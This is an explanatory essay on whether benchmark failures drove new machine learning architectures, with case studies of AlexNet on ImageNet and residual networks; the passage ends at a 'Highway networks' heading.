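# Did benchmark failures drive architectural innovation in machine learning?

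## How to tell whether a benchmark failure caused a design change

Researchers compare machine learning systems on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with data and a scoring rule. According to a common account, systems do badly on a benchmark, researchers look into why, and someone designs a new kind of system that overcomes the problem. A rival account holds that someone was already building the new design for other reasons, and the benchmark only brought it to other people's attention.

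The two accounts are hard to tell apart afterwards because in both, poor scores are followed by a new design and then better scores. The difference matters to anyone who funds benchmarks to encourage new designs.

### Models, training and held-out data

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model can have billions of them. Training means adjusting the parameters, usually in many small steps, until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. A model with enough parameters can memorise those examples, so a good score on them proves little. Researchers therefore score the model on examples kept out of training, called the held-out test set.

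The habit of testing methods on shared data goes back to the early 1960s. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Highleyman then offered to mail copies to anyone who asked. One method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters scored 19.6% on the shared cards. Bledsoe, one of those inventors, trained the method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten, which is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

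A modern benchmark of this type has four parts, as Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set them out: a problem, a dataset split in two, a metric and a public leaderboard. In their example, MNIST, the problem is to say which digit a small grey image shows. The error of a model $f$ on $n$ test images is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

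where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is the correct digit, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images. That figure is a fair estimate of how a model would do on new digits from the same source if the test images are independent of the model, come independently from that one source, and are numerous enough. Why one model beats another is a separate matter, and the score alone cannot settle it.

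### What can change, and what can fail

A new AI system may beat a benchmark because of a change to its architecture, its training method or its scaffold. The architecture is the structure of the computation inside the model, including its layers, its connections and how information moves between them. Engineers change the architecture when they replace a layer that has a separate parameter for every pixel with a convolutional layer, which slides one small set of parameters across the whole image. The training method is how they set the parameters, including the data, the objective and the reward. Adding mirrored copies of the training pictures changes only the training method. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts, such as a program that lets a language model run its code, read the error message and try again. Many celebrated responses to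 benchmarks changed only the training method or the scaffold, including much of the work on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. It therefore helps to check whether the architecture changed at all before asking why.

"Failure" is just as loose a word. A low overall score shows that a task is hard but almost nothing about why. A collapse on one kind of input is more informative. If a speech recogniser works well for adults but fails for children, its designers know where to look. Some researchers look for such collapses with diagnostic tasks, which are small artificial tasks that isolate one ability, such as recalling an earlier item in a list. Failure can also mean a stall, where scores may be respectable but have stopped rising. In 2006, Netflix's engineers could no longer improve its film recommendations much, and the company offered $1 million to anyone who could make them 10%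 more accurate. A stall is the most ambiguous kind of failure, because it may mean that the design has reached its limit or only that there is nothing more to learn from the data.

### Contests, and what they decide

Benchmarking became established in the United States in the late 1980s. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had funded AI for decades with few conditions, and the results had often been disappointing. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the remedy to Allen Sears, a programme manager who proposed a speech recognition contest in 1985. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate team would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Orr and Kang instead credit Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager who organised the first contest. The scheme, which became known as the common task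 framework, combined an agreed task, shared data and a neutral scorer, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, but they were soon testing their own systems every hour. Around the same time, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student named David Aha put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, and ranking algorithms on shared test data became routine in universities too.

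Two systems entered the first DARPA contest, in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University's used hand-written rules, and the company BBN's used a hidden Markov model. This statistical method treats speech as a sequence of unseen states and estimates from data how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. The statistical system won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won easily.

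Hidden Markov models were by then some twenty years old, so the contest had no part in their *origin*, the stage at which a problem prompts someone to think of a design. Linguists had dismissed the models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's entry. The contest played a large part in their *selection*, the stage at which researchers pick one design from among its rivals. Computers and digital recordings also helped, having only recently become good enough to train such models properly.

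A design that wins may still not reach *adoption*, the stage at which other people start to use it. In 2009, the team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached Netflix's 10% target with a blend of 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize but never put the winning system into service. The extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and the company had meanwhile moved into streaming, where it could see what customers watched instead of asking them for ratings.

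Elsewhere, a contest seems to have mattered most at this stage. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and says it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds. The benchmark was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on which a network called AlexNet won a contest in 2012. Wilson thinks acceptance might otherwise have taken many more years. He is well placed to judge, but this is one participant's view.

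Koch and Peterson claim more broadly that benchmarking created the conditions for deep learning as a whole. They argue that once accuracy mattered most, the approaches that gained most from extra data and faster processors had the advantage, and those with other strengths, such as being easy to explain or needing few examples, lost ground. Their evidence is 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018, in which publications on deep learning rise sharply in 2013 while work on other methods stays flat. The counts date the change well but cannot separate the effect of benchmarks from that of cheap graphics processors, and Koch and Peterson give weight to both. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, an analysis of the same period, argues that deep learning also strengthened the hold of benchmarks, because its models are so opaque that judging them by anything except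 scores became harder.

None of this gives much support to the common account that benchmark failures drove architectural innovation. Koch and Peterson point out that if a researcher's standing depends on beating the best existing score, the safest course is to start from the current best model and alter it slightly. In their view, benchmarks are good for identifying the best existing methods but rather bad for getting researchers to try new ones.

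In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025) reduces the field's method to one trick, the split between training and test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka take the phrase "iron rule" from Hardt for the norm that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. The rule doesn't require them to explain how they arrived at the algorithm. Its inventors would publish the same table of scores whether the idea came from a physics textbook or from studying a leaderboard, so historians can't use the table as evidence of where the idea came from.

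### Failed in use, or predicted to fail

Historians of technology faced a similar problem with aircraft engines. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), Edward Constant distinguished two situations that can lead engineers to abandon an established technology. In a functional failure, the technology falls short in use. In what he called a presumptive anomaly, it still works well, but science gives engineers reason to think it will fail under future conditions or that something radically different would do much better.

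The propeller was a case of the latter. As its tips approach the speed of sound, they generate shock waves that increase drag, so theory put a limit on how fast a propeller aircraft could usefully go. Engineers started work on the jet before propellers had failed in practice, and while the established engines were still improving. Spinardi and Slayton (2015), who discuss Constant's study in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, note that many manufacturers went on improving piston-engined airliners after the Second World War, when jet fighters had already seen combat.

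Model designers can foresee a problem before any benchmark reveals it. If the computation a method needs grows with the square of its input's length, a text a hundred times longer takes ten thousand times as much computation. A designer can work out on paper that the method will be impractical for whole books while its scores on paragraphs are still climbing. A replacement designed at that point addresses a real problem, but was not prompted by a benchmark failure. If somebody later builds a benchmark of long texts and the old method does very badly on it, it becomes very easy to conclude, wrongly, that this failure led to the replacement.

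### Four tests

A case passes the *precedence test* if someone had documented the failure before the designers had their idea. Dated scores, drafts, theses and code histories can all establish the order. Publication dates are a poor substitute, because a paper may describe an idea that is years old, and researchers often know about a failure from their own abandoned experiments long before anyone writes it up. The test is also easy to pass, because almost every task has a bad result on record, so almost any design comes after one.

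The *stated motive test* requires the designers themselves to give the failure as their reason, in the paper or in later testimony. The paper's introduction is the obvious place to look, but it can be unreliable. Authors often write it once they know which results came out well, and the iron rule gives them an incentive to present the benchmark they beat as their original target. ACM Queue's *Research for Practice* argues that papers should separate intuition from evidence-based conclusions and rule out other explanations, and it finds that machine learning papers often fail to do so. Interviews help, although people's memories drift towards the accepted story. A grant proposal or an email written before the results is better evidence than an introduction or an interview.

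The *fit test* is whether the new part of the design repairs the failure. Researchers check this with an ablation, a comparison in which only that part changes while the data and amount of training stay the same. The gain should appear on the inputs that caused the failure. Small gains are unreliable evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that the field should judge ideas rather than scores, cites studies in which a method's lead depended on the choice of test set, or in which changing the random seed (the arbitrary starting point of a training run) shifted results by more than the reported improvement. In *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, however, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describe ImageNot, a dataset they made as unlike ImageNet as they could except in scale and number of classes. Well-known image models ranked in the same order on both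 datasets, so large differences between architectures probably do carry over to new data, while small ones need repeated runs to confirm. Even if the new part repairs the failure, the failure may not have prompted the design, because the designer may never have heard of it.

The last test, the *counterfactual test*, is whether the design would probably have appeared without the failure. The evidence is indirect, such as independent inventors, earlier versions, or other benchmarks that would have exposed the same weakness. Independent invention is not conclusive. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each produced a working jet engine at about the same time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006), so the jet did not depend on either man. It may still have depended on the limits of the propeller, which were the same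 in both countries. Similarly, two laboratories that arrive at the same architecture while watching the same leaderboard may both be responding to the same benchmark failure.

### An invented case

A hypothetical benchmark tests whether systems can identify birds from 2,000 sound clips, 400 of which have two birds singing at once. The best system gets 70% of all clips right but only 31% of the overlapping ones, and the organisers publish that breakdown in March. In November a team publishes a paper on a network with two parallel branches, one for each singer. The paper's introduction cites the March figures, and the new network gets 58% of the overlapping clips right. This looks like a perfect example of the common account, in which a benchmark failure leads to a new design.

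Then someone reads the lead designer's doctoral thesis, which is two years older and contains the same two-branch layer, built to separate voices on telephone calls. The benchmark failure therefore did not precede the design. The team may have been honest about its motive, but that motive explains only why they tried the layer on birds.

The new architecture accounts for less of the improvement than it first appeared to. The team had also gathered three times as much training data, and when a rival laboratory trained the old network on the larger dataset, it scored 49%. The extra data therefore accounts for 18 of the 27 points gained, and the architecture for the other 9. On 400 clips, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a 9-point gap is probably not due to chance, though a 3-point gap could easily have been.

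A speech laboratory abroad had published a similar layer that summer without having heard of the bird benchmark, so the design would have appeared anyway. But the two-branch network beat six other groups' designs for overlapping song, and within a year most birdsong projects had switched to it. The benchmark failure therefore didn't lead to the design's invention, but it did a good deal to get the design selected and adopted.

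## ImageNet and AlexNet, 2010 to 2012

Most of the design of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was older than the contest, and its designers wanted ImageNet for its pictures at least as much as for its scores. AlexNet is nevertheless the usual example given by the many computer vision researchers who credit the ImageNet benchmark with the rapid progress of object recognition in the 2010s. The contest results appear to support them, because scores barely improved for two years before AlexNet, a different kind of system, made over a third fewer errors than its nearest rival.

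### The contest and its first two years

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later Stanford, built ImageNet because she had learned from a much smaller dataset that vision algorithms do better with more, and more varied, pictures. She was hardly thinking about neural networks, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Li and a student calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. They instead paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and finished in two years, with 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories.

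The annual contest, which began in 2010, used a subset of ImageNet. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the original task as identifying which of 1,000 object classes a photograph shows. Contestants got about 1.2 million labelled pictures for training, and in the first year the organisers scored their entries on 150,000 others.

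Each photograph has only one correct label, but many show several things, and a system that names the table before the teapot has hardly gone wrong. Systems therefore get five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five are wrong:

$$e_5 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i \notin T_5(x_i)\,\big]$$

Here $T_5(x_i)$ is the set of five labels that the system ranks highest for picture $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the bracket equals 1 if the correct label is missing from the set and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would give a 99.5% error. Researchers also report the top-1 error, which counts only the first guess.

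A team led by NEC won the ImageNet challenge in 2010 with a top-5 error of 28.2%, and one from Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8%. Both teams described each picture with hand-designed features, such as SIFT, which records the directions of edges in small patches, and then trained support vector machines on those features. A support vector machine separates two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.

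Li saw these results as a stall and began to wonder whether ImageNet was too difficult for most algorithms. But two contests are little evidence of a stall, and the organisers had replaced 321 of the 1,000 classes between them, so comparing results on the 2010 test images alone is safer. The best published error on those images had fallen from 28.2% to 25.7% before AlexNet, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 AlexNet paper.

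The 2012 contest gave better evidence of a stall. Three teams using hand-designed features finished with error rates between 26.2% and 27.1%, which looks a lot like a ceiling for that approach. But nobody could see this until the results came out, and AlexNet had won the same contest, so the evidence came too late to influence its design.

### What AlexNet did

AlexNet uses no hand-designed features. It passes the colour values of a 224-by-224-pixel picture through five convolutional layers. The first slides 96 small filters across the picture in steps of four pixels. Pooling layers after three of these layers keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, then turn the result into a probability for each of the 1,000 classes. Training sets all 60 million parameters, including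 the filters.

The official results from ImageNet (2012) list two entries from SuperVision, the University of Toronto team of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. One had an error rate of 15.3% using extra images from the wider ImageNet collection, and the other had 16.4% using only the images that every team had. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. The fair margin is therefore 9.8 points, slightly less than the 10.9 that the paper's abstract implies. Both Toronto entries averaged several networks, but a single network still achieved 18.2% on the validation images, which contestants use to check their systems during development.

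According to an analysis on the ImageNet website, AlexNet beat the runner-up in nearly all of the 1,000 classes. The older methods' weakness was not limited to one kind of picture, so designers could learn very little from their results about what to change.

### Where the parts came from

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, was training convolutional networks to read handwritten digits by about 1990, and banks were using them to read cheques by the mid-1990s. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many parameters, but few other differences in architecture, according to a history published by Understanding AI.

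There were some, and Krizhevsky and colleagues were careful to say where they came from and, in most cases, how much each one helped.

| Part of AlexNet | Earlier history | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | LeCun's digit networks, by 1990 | Removing a middle layer adds about 2 points to top-1 error |
| Rectified linear units | Nair and Hinton, 2010 | A small test network trains six times faster |
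| Response normalisation, which makes neighbouring filters compete | Resembles a 2009 scheme by Jarrett and colleagues | Top-5 error falls by 1.2 points |
| Overlapping pooling | A variant of ordinary pooling | Top-5 error falls by 0.3 points |
| Network split across two graphics processors | Resembles a 2011 design by Cireşan and colleagues | Top-5 error falls by 1.2 points |

Krizhevsky and colleagues considered the rectified linear unit the most important of the new features. Each unit in a network adds up its inputs and passes the total through a fixed function. Older networks used functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which flatten out for large totals, so that changing a parameter makes almost no difference to the output and training becomes very slow. A rectified linear unit computes $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, which does not flatten out for positive totals. The team measured the speed-up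 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. They doubted that they could have experimented with such large networks without rectified linear units.

The other three new features lowered the top-5 error by a total of 2.7 points, if their separate gains can be added. AlexNet's error on the 2010 test images was 17.0%, 8.7 points below the previous best, so these features account for less than a third of the improvement. Even that share is too high, because the gain attributed to using two processors came from the network's larger size. The one-processor network used for comparison had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers.

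AlexNet also relied on dropout, a training method that switches off half the units in certain layers at random each time the network processes a training picture, so no unit can depend on particular others being there. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, first tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where it cut a standard network's errors from 160 to about 130. They then tested it on the 2010 ImageNet pictures and reported a top-1 error of 42.4% with dropout and 48.6% without, against a previous best of 45.7%.

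This comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout, because the network without dropout also lacked two fully connected layers, according to an appendix. Hinton and colleagues had removed those layers because they worsened results without dropout, so the comparison probably understates what dropout did. The paper is from July 2012, two months before the contest, so the Toronto group had already beaten the best published result on ImageNet while the other teams were still preparing their entries.

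The software was older too. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, written for the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2025) reports that Krizhevsky had already written cuda-convnet, a program for training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. It ran on graphics processors, which were made for video games and do many small calculations at once. For ImageNet, Krizhevsky extended it to use two of these processors, in a computer in a bedroom at his parents' house.

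Splitting the network across processors is the one part of the architecture that clearly began with ImageNet. Its 1.2 million pictures were enough to train a network too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on a single processor. The split was therefore a response to the size of the training set, and it would have been just as necessary if the support vector machines had been doing well.

DanNet, another convolutional network, won contests before AlexNet did. Dan Cireşan and others trained it on graphics processors in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, and Hsu credits it with winning four image recognition contests in 2011. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) dates the team's four wins from May 2011 to September 2012, so perhaps not all of them came in 2011. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite Cireşan's work and compare their two-processor design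 with it. Because they knew about DanNet, it is not quite the independent invention that would settle the counterfactual test. It does show that large convolutional networks were being developed on graphics processors without any help from ImageNet.

### A test and a supply of pictures

ImageNet was both a test with a leaderboard and a source of labelled pictures for training. Most benchmarks serve both purposes to some extent, but ImageNet's training data was unusually important. Hsu writes that Sutskever believed neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 persuaded Krizhevsky to train one on ImageNet. Anyone who believed this would want a very large set of labelled pictures, whether or not others had done badly on it.

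AlexNet needed the contest's 1.2 million training pictures. It had 60 million parameters, and even with that many pictures it overfitted (memorised its training pictures and did worse on new ones) until the team added dropout and large numbers of shifted and mirrored copies. PASCAL VOC, the better-established contest at the time, had fewer than 20,000 pictures in 2010. Training a network on the full ImageNet collection before training it on the contest's pictures reduced the error further, from 18.2% to 16.6%, though this network also had an extra layer. In their 2017 epilogue, Krizhevsky and colleagues describe Li's labelled dataset as the "essential missing ingredient".

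The leaderboard was also of some use during development. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network until it beat the competition, and the team ran most of its experiments on data from 2010, the only year for which the test labels were public. With a private dataset and held-out images, they could have measured whether each change helped, but not how far ahead of other teams they were.

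The Toronto group needed the ImageNet pictures to build something very like AlexNet, but they did not need Li to hold a contest. A contest on the scale of PASCAL VOC would not have given them enough pictures.

### Whether another dataset would have picked the same designs

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) introduced a dataset of the same name to test how much ImageNet's particular pictures mattered. Salaudeen and Hardt matched ImageNet's scale, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures in each, but changed almost everything else. They took the pictures from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than 5 billion captioned pictures from the web. For the classes, they chose nouns from WordNet, the database of English words that Li had used, but left out every noun in ImageNet.

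To build ImageNot, researchers used a language model with no exposure to ImageNet to find captions close in meaning to the definition of each chosen noun. Nobody checked the labels, and many are wrong. ImageNet has 147 categories of dog, while ImageNot has classes such as "cleats" and "batter". A neural network could tell which dataset a picture came from 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures from scratch on the new pictures: AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet (a residual network), DenseNet, MobileNet, EfficientNet, the Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt. They worried that a researcher who expects a certain ranking may keep adjusting a model's settings until it ranks where expected, so they fixed the rules beforehand. They started with the settings that had worked on ImageNet, allowed changes to the same few for every architecture, and gave each the same number of attempts.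 If a model failed to train at all, they could widen the search, but only for all nine.

The nine networks ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, ranging from about 40% for AlexNet to 60% for EfficientNet, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. On both datasets, EfficientNet classified about one and a half times as many pictures correctly as AlexNet. However, networks trained first on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10 did better than those that started on ImageNot. ImageNet was therefore fairly easy to replace as a test, but its carefully labelled pictures were more useful for training.

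Salaudeen and Hardt go further and suggest that ImageNot could have induced the same improvements if it had been the field's benchmark at the time. Their experiment can't show this, because all nine architectures already existed and their designers had mostly seen ImageNet scores as they worked. Ranking the architectures again on new images is good evidence of which ones another benchmark would have favoured, but much weaker evidence of what researchers would have invented while using that benchmark. The experiment also leaves out the support vector machines of 2010 and 2011. AlexNet would probably have beaten them on ImageNot too, but nobody has tested this.

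In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion. They took 19 networks trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and retrained them on six datasets that specialists had collected for practical purposes. The datasets contained images of wild animals photographed by automatic cameras, diseased eyes, proteins in human cells, skin lesions, cassava leaves and land seen from satellites.

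Among the networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, better ImageNet scores brought little or no benefit on four of the six practical tasks. On those four, ten extra points on ImageNet went with a gain of half a point or less. On the other two, the gain was about 1 point for the animals and 3 for the proteins. Fang and colleagues still improved results on the eye pictures by using extra data and more varied distortions of the training pictures, so the networks had not simply reached the limit of what was possible. With the same help, a much deeper network did slightly worse than a shallower one.

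The two studies conflict less than they seem to. ImageNot's pictures come from the web, like ImageNet's, while those of Fang and colleagues do not. The flattening also appears only among architectures later than VGG (2014). Over the whole range, starting with AlexNet, scores on the practical datasets rise with scores on ImageNet. The big early gains seem to reflect better image recognition in general, while some of the later ones may be specific to the kind of photograph that people put online.

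### Acceptance, and what counted as better

Krizhevsky presented the results in Florence in October 2012. Hsu reports that some veteran researchers were not convinced but soon changed their minds. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and Russakovsky and colleagues found that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. By 2014 almost all teams did.

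Andrew Gordon Wilson's view that neural networks might otherwise have taken many more years to gain acceptance rests on this sudden change. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, he adds that without such benchmarks they might not have been accepted even by 2023. This seems too strong, because neural networks were already doing well in speech recognition, graphics processors were getting cheaper, and DanNet was winning contests. Still, most vision researchers remained unpersuaded until AlexNet, which changed their minds within about a year. Wilson is probably right that ImageNet sped up acceptance, though nobody can say by how much.

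Dotan and Milli argue that this win mattered so much more than DanNet's partly because ImageNet was much bigger, which made people hope that the success would carry over to other problems. They also argue that the contest changed what researchers meant by a better model. Some methods do best with a small dataset, and others overtake them only with plenty of data and computing power, so the choice of how much data a contest supplies partly decides which method wins. After 2012, they say, the field came to treat large datasets and heavy computation as the normal conditions for judging a method, and deep learning does best under those conditions.

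They point out that the computing power behind landmark systems doubled about every two years until 2012, and then about every three and a half months. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any successful method that needs a lot of computation would speed up this growth, whatever people thought about standards. No one set up the contest to suit neural networks, either. Li chose its scale years earlier, and for two years support vector machines were used on the same pictures with no competition from deep learning. But the argument holds even if no one planned the outcome. A different method might well have won a contest with twenty pictures per class, and it would have had just as good a claim to be the best.

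### Verdict

AlexNet's architecture fails the precedence test because convolutional networks were about twenty years old when the ImageNet contest began. The decision to train one on ImageNet narrowly passes, since the supposed stall had lasted only one or two contests when Sutskever and Krizhevsky began in 2011.

The stated motive test goes against the common account. In their introduction, Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that recognising real objects takes a great many pictures because the objects vary so much, that such pictures had recently become available, and that graphics processors could now handle a large enough network. They do not mention that earlier entrants had stalled. Given the iron rule, this omission is fairly strong evidence against the account.

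On fit, AlexNet ended the stall, but mainly because it was a much larger version of an old design, trained on far more data. The result of the counterfactual test depends on whether one removes ImageNet's scores or its images. Judging by DanNet, similar networks would probably have appeared without the poor scores of 2010 and 2011, but a network of AlexNet's size would not have appeared until there was another image collection as large.

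The benchmark failure therefore played little part in AlexNet's origin, although the benchmark's training data played a large one. The contest was decisive in selecting AlexNet over hand-designed features, which it beat by a margin far too wide to be luck. The contest mattered at least as much for adoption, because it convinced people who had dismissed earlier wins by the same kind of network.

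## Residual networks and the failure of deeper networks, 2015

After AlexNet, researchers won the ImageNet contest by adding layers. AlexNet had eight in 2012, and the two leading networks of 2014, VGG and GoogLeNet, had 19 and 22. Over those two years the winning top-5 error fell from 16.4% to 6.7%, according to *Deep Residual Learning*, the contest slides of He, Zhang and colleagues (2015). But when researchers tried adding many more layers, their networks got worse. Kaiming He's team at Microsoft Research responded with the residual network, which won the 2015 contest with up to 152 layers. This case supports the common account much better than AlexNet does, although the failure that prompted it didn't appear on any leaderboard.

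### The degradation problem

He and Sun (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, looked for networks that were accurate but quick to run. As a side experiment, they took a network with nine convolutional layers and added copies of the last one, changing nothing else. Top-1 error on ImageNet fell from 34.5% to 33.9% with four extra layers, then rose to 34.2% with eight.

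Those differences are small, but He and Sun found that their deepest networks did clearly worse even on the training images, so overfitting could not be the cause. This rise in training error with depth became known as the degradation problem.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by He, Sun and two colleagues, reports a larger drop in accuracy, with top-1 error rising from 33.8% for a 14-layer network to 38.6% for a 30-layer one. The team wondered whether they were adding depth in the wrong way, or whether the task was too simple to need it. For their most accurate networks, they stopped at 22 layers and put more filters in each layer, which brought the top-5 error down to 4.94%.

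*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used a simple construction to show why the problem is surprising. A trained 18-layer network can be extended to 34 layers by inserting 16 layers that each pass on exactly what they receive. The new network gives the same answers as the old one, so it has the same training error. A 34-layer network at least as good as the 18-layer one therefore exists, but the training method had failed to find it.

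### How a residual block works

The argument suggests that ordinary layers find it hard to learn to change nothing. He and colleagues' remedy was to make this the starting point. Suppose a few layers in the middle of a network ought to compute some function $H(x)$ of their input $x$. Instead of training them to produce $H(x)$ directly, the designers train them to produce only the difference between output and input, $F(x) = H(x) - x$. A shortcut then carries $x$ around the layers and adds it back:

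$$y = F(x) + x$$

To see why this helps, suppose that a layer receives the numbers 3 and 1 and would do best to pass them on unchanged. A plain layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights, and training starts with small random weights, for example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.1 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The plain layer has almost erased its input. Training must bring the two diagonal weights to exactly 1 and the others to exactly 0 for the layer to pass its input on unchanged. A residual block with the same weights adds the input back and outputs 3.2 and 1.1. This is already close to the input, and training only has to shrink the weights towards zero to bring it closer.

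In real residual networks, $F$ contains two or three convolutional layers, and leaving the signal unchanged is rarely best. Kaiming He and colleagues hypothesized that the best change is usually small, and that a small change is easier to learn than a whole new signal. They found some support for this in the layers' measured outputs, which were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones.

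### The comparison with plain networks

Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain and residual networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The shortcuts in the residual networks had no parameters, so the plain and residual networks of each depth had the same width and number of parameters, and differed only in the shortcuts.

| Layers | Plain network, top-1 error | Residual network, top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
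| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer plain network did only 0.6 points worse than the 18-layer one, which would be weak evidence by itself, but its training error was also higher throughout training. Adding shortcuts made almost no difference at 18 layers, where there was little degradation to correct, but reduced error by 3.5 points at 34 layers.

The team saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures that Krizhevsky had used. Plain networks got worse as depth increased from 20 layers to 56, and one with 110 layers had an error above 60%. The error of residual networks fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110, in the best of five runs. A residual network with 1,202 layers had a higher error of 7.93%, but its training error was below 0.1%, so in this case the team could reasonably attribute the worse result to overfitting.

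They combined six residual networks for the contest and reached a top-5 error of 3.57%, compared with 6.66% for the 2014 winner. The shortcuts don't account for the whole gain, since the same team had already reached 4.94% without them. But added depth had become useful, and the 152-layer network needed less computation than the 19-layer VGG network.

### What had failed

Researchers could see the degradation problem only by training networks of several depths and comparing their training errors. On the ImageNet leaderboard in early 2015, deeper networks appeared to be doing very well, because the leaderboard listed only the test scores of entries that teams chose to submit, and no team would submit a 30-layer network that had performed worse than a 14-layer one.

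Published test scores had hinted at the problem. VGG's 16-layer and 19-layer networks did about equally well, which might have meant either that progress had stalled or that 16 layers were enough for the task. The training errors ruled out the second explanation, because a network with more layers than it needs should still fit its training images at least as well as a shallower one.

ImageNet mattered mainly because of successes on the benchmark, rather than failures. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (He et al., 2015) begins with the evidence that the leading ImageNet results all came from very deep networks, then asks whether stacking more layers is enough to build better ones. Without those results, a team that found a 30-layer network performed worse than a 14-layer one could have settled for 14 layers.

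### Whether vanishing gradients were the cause

Researchers already had a standard explanation for why deep networks were hard to train, called the vanishing gradient problem. Training relies on gradients, which measure how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The computer calculates them backwards from the output, multiplying by another factor at each layer. If that factor is typically a half, the gradient shrinks to about a billionth of its size over 30 layers, and the early layers hardly learn.

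Microsoft's announcement of the 2015 win attributed the failure of deeper networks to signals vanishing as they pass through the layers. Kaiming He and colleagues argued against this explanation in their paper. They had used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, and had checked that the gradients in their plain networks were a healthy size. They also tried training for three times as long, but the deeper plain networks still had higher error than the shallower ones. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, and left the reason to later work.

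A later result suggests that shortcuts were not the only possible way to prevent degradation. *Improving Deep Neural Network with Multiple Parametric Exponential Linear Units* (2016) describes plain networks with batch normalisation that did more than 4 points worse on ImageNet with 30 layers than with 15. Without batch normalisation, and with starting weights chosen to suit a different kind of unit, 30 layers did better than 15. Thirty layers is far fewer than 152, but the result shows that degradation at a given depth depends on how training is set up.

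Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, studied simplified networks in which each shortcut skips a single layer. They proved that every such residual network has an exact plain equivalent with the same number of parameters. At the start of training, the two differ only in that certain weights in the plain equivalent are near 1 instead of near 0. With 44 layers, the simplified plain networks had an error of 22.1%, compared with 11.8% for the residual ones. This fits the argument from construction, because both kinds of network can compute the same things but only the residual ones start with weights that train well. It also makes architecture harder to separate from training method, since in this simple case changing the starting weights would have the same effect as adding the shortcut. The proof does not cover the full residual block, whose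 shortcut skips at least two layers.

### Highway networks

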